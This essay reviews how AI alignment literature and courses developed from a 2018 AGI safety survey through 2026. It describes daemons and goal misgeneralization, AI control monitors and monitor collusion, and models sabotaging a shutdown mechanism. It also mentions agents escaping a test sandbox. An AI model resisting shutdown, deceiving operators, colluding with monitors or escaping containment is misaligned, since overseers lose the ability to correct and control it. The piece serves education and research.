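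In 2018 people discussed a version of the inner alignment problem under the name "optimization daemons". Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, explains that part of an AI system may turn during training into an agent, or daemon, that pursues a different goal. That goal may be useful to the system at first, but the daemon could gain power and make the whole system serve that goal, even if the designers had written a reward function that captured human values.

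Shah was summarising a post by Paul Christiano, who suggested that choosing the fastest program for a task might prevent daemons. A daemon has to work out whether to do the task honestly or mislead its designers, and a program that skipped this step would be faster. Christiano posed an open mathematical question based on this idea, asking whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can ever contain a daemon.

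Shah thought daemons were unlikely in the neural networks of the time but could arise in larger ones. He also wrote that "the vast majority of current research would not solve this problem", because the fault lies in the training process, not the training signal. An agent could receive perfect feedback on every maze and still learn to look for green doors. This is a serious point about the review, whose longest chapter begins with ways to improve the signal.

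The newsletter is dated 14 May, eight days before the date on the arXiv version. Everitt and colleagues were still adding material after 14 May, since they cite *AI and compute*, which OpenAI published on 16 May. Shah also listed an explanation of daemons as background reading, so the idea was not new that week. But it was far from settled, and Shah said he did not know what to think about it and wanted more clarity.

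Everitt, Lea and Hutter came close to the subject of daemons by citing Christiano's argument about malign beliefs, which also concerns an agent that turns up inside a system built for something else. In that argument the agent is part of a hypothesis about the world, while a daemon is a product of training. Shah links the two ideas by noting that daemons seem to be a problem for Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI uses. A newcomer who read only the review would learn about Christiano's argument, the more exotic of the two, but not about daemons.

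The review leaves out fairness altogether, although researchers had plenty of evidence of unfair systems by then. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The review's focus on AGI partly justifies its neglect of bias, which many people in the field saw as a separate subject. Larks largely set it aside too. But Everitt and colleagues include other faults of existing systems, such as image classifiers that can be fooled by small changes to an image. They also say that the choice of training data may affect which moral theory a machine ends up with. A closely related question is whose faces or opinions are in the data, which researchers could already study in real products.

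### What came later

Everitt and colleagues called reinforcement learning the most promising framework for AGI. OpenAI released its first GPT language model on 11 June 2018, less than three weeks after the date on the arXiv version, so they could not reasonably have been expected to foresee what followed. Reinforcement learning remains important, but developers now usually apply it to a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. Such a model starts with a good deal of knowledge about what people value and how they test AI systems, whereas most of the agents in the review's examples start with none and have to learn about dangers such as cliffs by trial and error.

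Evan Hubinger and co-workers named inner alignment and treated it in full in a 2019 paper on learned optimisation. In February 2025 Jan Betley and co-workers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it did so about 20% of the time. The result shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour well beyond that task, but not that the model had acquired a stable goal of its own, which is the concern of the argument about daemons.

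Researchers now also test models for deception, for instance by putting a model in a situation where misleading its operators would help it finish a task. Such tests are weaker evidence if the model recognises them as tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did. In May 2025 Joe Needham and co-workers gave models 1,000 test and real-world transcripts and asked which were tests. The best model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

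Figure 1 of the review includes the label "absent supervisor", which DeepMind researchers had used for the question of whether an agent behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss the question under that name, so a newcomer would have had little reason to notice it.

### The policy chapter

The chapter on public policy aged fastest. Everitt and colleagues wrote that one could say "public policy on AGI does not exist". Governments had policies on AI in general, which mostly combined funding with early work on ethics and law. The EU and its industry partners had committed over 3 billion euros to AI and robotics. China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Trump administration had dropped Obama's plans for a federal framework and was concentrating on military AI and cyber-security.

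A passage on EU policy was already out of date when the review was released, in a text dated 22 May 2018. It described the EU's overall policy framework as still missing and due "no earlier than April 2018", but the European Commission had published its AI strategy on 25 April.

The arguments about regulation have lasted better than the news. Seth Baum warned that rules imposed from outside could backfire, because researchers would look for ways around them. He preferred measures that make researchers want to build safe systems, such as new social norms, and was open to combining these with rules. Others wanted a global regulator. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that sharing information between teams could make a race to AGI more dangerous. For example, a team that knows it is only slightly behind has more reason to skimp on safety.

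Governments have since made substantial progress towards regulating the systems whose risks the review discusses. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act defines these as models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, which is close to the review's definition of AGI without the comparison to humans. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists problems with controlling a model and aligning it with human intent among the risks to watch.

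The EU law mainly puts duties on developers, while American arrangements in 2026 let officials examine models before their release. A newcomer who relied on the review's policy chapter would not expect either approach. They might also not realise that the Future of Humanity Institute, which the chapter lists among the academic organisations working on AI, closed in 2024.

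## The reviews and courses that replaced it

Reviews, surveys, reports and courses now share the job that Everitt, Lea and Hutter attempted in 20 pages of text. Periodic reviews cover recent work, and academic surveys sort the field into categories. Reports from laboratories and governments set out which risks an institution takes seriously and how it plans to respond. Courses select a small part of the literature and put it in order. Everitt and colleagues mention two courses, at MIT and Stanford, but only in a passage about when AGI might arrive, where they cite the MIT course as a sign that the idea was becoming mainstream.

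### Keeping up with new work

Larks's annual reviews ran from 2016 to 2021. Rohin Shah's 2020 review covers 2018 and 2019, starting roughly where Everitt and colleagues stopped. Since 2023 the main series has been the "Shallow review". Its third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, came out in December 2025 and organises about 800 links. The compilers went through every alignment paper on arXiv and every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. One of their aims was to help new researchers orient themselves and learn the standing criticisms of each approach.

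They chose the word "shallow" because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. That is enough time to find out that a line of work exists and who is doing it, but hardly enough to judge whether it succeeds. A newcomer should treat the entries as pointers to papers, much like the 2018 review's one-sentence summaries.

The accompanying website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), also matches research agendas to a list of core problems. It links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 to corrigibility, both clusters in the 2018 review. The list follows one view of the field, which the site calls "orthodox", and agendas differ greatly in size, so the numbers are only a rough guide to how much attention each problem gets.

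### A survey from Peking University

The closest successor in form is *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues, led from Peking University. They describe it as "comprehensive yet beginner-friendly" and also run a website with tutorials and collections of papers. The survey's February 2024 revision has about 60 pages before the references, three times as many as the 2018 review.

Ji and colleagues start from four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. They then divide the research into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment means training a system to behave as people intend, which covers learning from feedback and learning to cope with situations that differ from the training data. Backward alignment means gathering evidence about whether the training worked, and governing the system accordingly. This structure helps a newcomer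 more than the 2018 review's seven parallel clusters because the chapters follow the order in which a developer meets the problems.

The most important addition is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Ji and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment in the video game CoinRun, which shows the same ambiguity as the green door example. When researchers moved the coin from its usual place, an agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

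Ji and colleagues separate this from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward, as the boat-racing agent did, but they admit the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a chatbot gives a detailed answer to a dangerous question. If its raters would have marked that answer down, the chatbot has generalized badly from its training. If they had been rewarding helpful answers even when those were dangerous, it has learned what they taught it. The two problems have different remedies, but someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which one occurred.

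Ji and colleagues also cover safety evaluations, the governance of openly released models and the training of chatbots on human preferences. They discuss language models' biases about gender, sexual identity and immigrant status, which fills part of the gap Everitt and colleagues left on fairness.

### Google DeepMind's plan

The 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues is more than 100 pages long, but it is not a survey. It presents the research that they think matters most for a company building advanced AI, and they say in the introduction that they do not aim to cover the whole field. Everitt, who co-wrote the 2018 review, was a core contributor. The paper cites the review as background, as one of five earlier surveys of AGI safety or parts of it, alongside the one by Ji and colleagues.

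Their idea of AGI is more specific than the review's. They consider a system that does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that somebody will build one by 2030. Because that leaves little time, they favour measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. They also recommend longer-term bets such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, but leave them outside their main plan. Much of the work that Everitt and colleagues drew on in 2018 was of that kind.

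The plan divides risks according to who, if anyone, means harm. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the AI system to do damage. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Mistakes happen when the system does not realise that its actions will do harm, and structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. Most of the seven clusters of 2018 fit somewhere in this scheme, though loosely:

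| Cluster in 2018 | Risk area in 2025 | Treatment by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | Misalignment | Central; AI systems help people judge the answers of other AI systems |
| Reliability | Misalignment | Partly covered; they leave goal drift for future work |
| Corrigibility | Misalignment | Spread over several measures, such as pausing after bad feedback |
| Security | Misuse, partly misalignment | Central; includes theft of models and users who get round safeguards |
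| Safe learning | Mostly mistakes | Largely out of scope |
| Intelligibility | None | A tool that strengthens the other defences |
| Societal consequences | Mostly structural risks | Out of scope |

The clusters match the risk areas only loosely because the clusters are research questions, while the risk areas are ways harm can happen. Intelligibility has no row in the newer scheme because understanding a system helps address several risks. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly, to include even a bias that a model has picked up as a kind of instinct, so a reader who takes the word in its everyday sense will classify too many failures as mistakes.

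They set mistakes aside because ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, should make severe harm from them unlikely. Among other measures, they briefly suggest a shield that checks an action before the system carries it out. This is similar to the second network that Saunders and colleagues trained in 2017 to stop an agent from jumping off cliffs.

The DeepMind plan concentrates on two risks, misuse and misalignment, though it gives misuse far fewer pages. The 2018 review has no cluster for misuse and covers it mainly in the policy chapter, citing a report by Miles Brundage and co-workers from 14 organisations. The added attention to misuse is probably the largest change of emphasis between the two documents. A developer in 2025 had millions of users to worry about, while the agents in the 2018 review mostly had a single human supervisor.

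The plan's second line of defence, in case training fails, is what researchers call AI control. Developers treat the AI system as they would an employee who might be disloyal, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. A monitor that takes little compute reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one. To test these safeguards, a red team, whose job is to attack them, trains or instructs the model to attempt something harmful, and the developers see how far it gets.

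The nearest equivalent in 2018 was "boxing", or restricting an AGI's contact with the world. Everitt and colleagues thought that a box might not hold a highly intelligent system but could still be useful for more limited ones. Shah and colleagues similarly do not claim that their defences would work against arbitrarily capable systems. They also warn that AI monitors might collude with the model they are supposed to watch.

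### Official reports

Governments had no counterpart to the review in 2018. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safety measures work. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control over the content, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's 2026 briefing of the same title.

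The International AI Safety Report's organisers added shorter updates because the field was moving too quickly for an annual report, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). They published two, on 15 October and 25 November 2025. A newcomer looking for research questions can turn to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July. It is organised around assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them, and has a section on how to assess the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

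### Courses

The most influential course began as AGI Safety Fundamentals. Richard Ngo, who had worked on AGI safety at DeepMind and then moved to OpenAI, designed the curriculum. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals Alignment* describes discussions led by someone who knows the field, followed by a project. Reynolds lists the weekly topics in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. Students read about badly specified rewards and then goal misgeneralization. They then spent two weeks on supervising AI systems at tasks that people cannot easily check. After a week on interpretability, they chose between governance and agent foundations. Each week's material took 80 to 110 minutes.

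BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that grew out of a group in Cambridge, took over the course and now runs several. In late 2026 its main technical offering was *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour course taken over six days or six weeks. In each of the six units, students spend two to three hours reading and writing, then two hours in an online discussion with about eight others and an expert. They need to know roughly how developers train large language models, which a two-hour introduction covers.

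The units in BlueDot Impact's course cover, in order, the technical challenge, training, detecting danger, understanding AI, minimising harm and starting to contribute. Agent foundations, which was an option in 2023, has no unit. In the third unit, students spend an hour on how one company tests its models, choosing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Unit 5 includes readings on how a small group could use AI to seize power and how people might gradually lose influence to AI systems. Everitt and colleagues mention shifts in power and new kinds of warfare in one sentence but don't work through how they might happen.

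*Unit 1* of BlueDot Impact's course has ten core and optional readings on why it is hard to build AI safely. The 2018 review would fit best there, but it is not one of them. *Unit 2* lists the DeepMind plan as core reading, but allows 25 minutes in total for the plan and two other pieces, so students can read only a small part of its 108 pages.

Someone who prefers a textbook can use *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), from the French Center for AI Safety. It grew out of a seminar with talks, workshops and exercises at the École Normale Supérieure, a French university, so it has some of the breadth of a survey and is ordered like a course.

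### What each would tell a newcomer about shutdown

These sources give very different reading lists on how to keep an AI system from resisting shutdown or correction. The 2018 review has about a page on this problem, called corrigibility, and cites nine papers. Most are mathematical, including the off-switch game and both sides of the dispute about whether a robot should ever ignore its off switch. In a more practical paper, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued that an off switch may come too late if nobody has noticed the misbehaviour, and suggested continually testing an agent in simulated ethical situations.

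The survey by Ji and colleagues has no section named after shutdown or corrigibility, though it lists avoiding shutdown among the things a power-seeking system might do. A reader would have to start from controllability, one of the four alignment objectives, and look for the section on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in the chapter on feedback. A newcomer could learn the general idea from this survey, but would find the debate about off switches more easily in the shorter 2018 review.

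The BlueDot course takes an experimental approach. One of the four core readings on evaluations in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* is Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which examines Palisade Research's finding that some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. The DeepMind researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. When the model requested its third problem, it also received a warning that requesting another would shut it down.

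With no advice on what to do, the model immediately accepted the shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs. It often tried to save or submit its answers first, so many of the other runs were not sabotage. When the researchers told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, the figure rose to 84%. It rose to 100% when they made clear that this instruction took priority over the maths, and stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. They concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive.

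One commenter replied that this missed the point, because a model that obeys a clear instruction may still have worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it, and such reasoning may become harder to override as models get better at long tasks. Another thought that following instructions was enough to explain the results, without any general tendency towards self-preservation.

The 2018 review helps with this dispute. Its argument that an agent has reason to avoid shutdown applies to any goal, including solving a set of maths problems. The argument doesn't depend on a survival drive, so evidence against one doesn't refute it. But the review doesn't prepare a newcomer for how much a model's behaviour depends on the wording of its instructions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, confirms that several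 sometimes subvert the shutdown mechanism and that the strength, clarity and position of the instruction all matter. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally set rules.

A student can also test the claim. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a participant's one-week attempt to replicate Palisade's set-up. This kind of exercise fits Carey's advice that newcomers should learn by reproducing papers, and neither survey offers anything comparable.

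### Surveys and courses compared

The shutdown example shows that a survey's main advantage is breadth. Nine papers give a reader several competing approaches, while a single core reading gives one experiment and one interpretation of it. A survey is also fixed, so anyone can check and cite what Everitt and colleagues wrote in May 2018, whereas a course page may change without notice.

Surveys also depend less on one teacher's judgement. Ngo's choices for the original course spread to BlueDot and then to France, where the seminar behind the AI Safety Atlas textbook was "loosely inspired" by the same curriculum, according to the Atlas's page on Manifund, a funding site. A student group at MIT also uses the old name for an eight-week reading group, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). If Ngo underrated a topic in the early versions, students in several countries may have missed it. Laboratory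 reports also have a selection problem, since Shah and colleagues openly choose what suits a company like theirs.

Courses are better at showing newcomers where to start, and the review's lack of a reading order was one of its main weaknesses for them. A student who misunderstands the off-switch problem can ask someone. Courses can also keep up with events. In June and July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the restricted environment of a cyber-security test and coordinated on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. By early December, students in a unit of BlueDot Impact's governance teaching, *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, were comparing an outside investigation with OpenAI's own account and asking what each left out.

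The published evidence on the course's results is weak. BlueDot Impact reports training more than 10,000 people since 2022, with "100s" now working on making AI go well. According to a copy of its site on Longterm Wiki, 25% of graduates report landing "impactful roles" within six months. That would be 2,500 out of 10,000 people, whereas "100s" suggests fewer than 1,000. The difference may come from how BlueDot defines a role or from which graduates answered. Neither figure shows how much the course contributed, because BlueDot chooses its students from applicants, some of whom are already researchers, and there is no comparison with similar people who did not take it.

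Newcomers can read both. BlueDot Impact assigns the DeepMind plan in its technical course and the Shallow review in Unit 1 of its project course, where students use it to look for something to work on.
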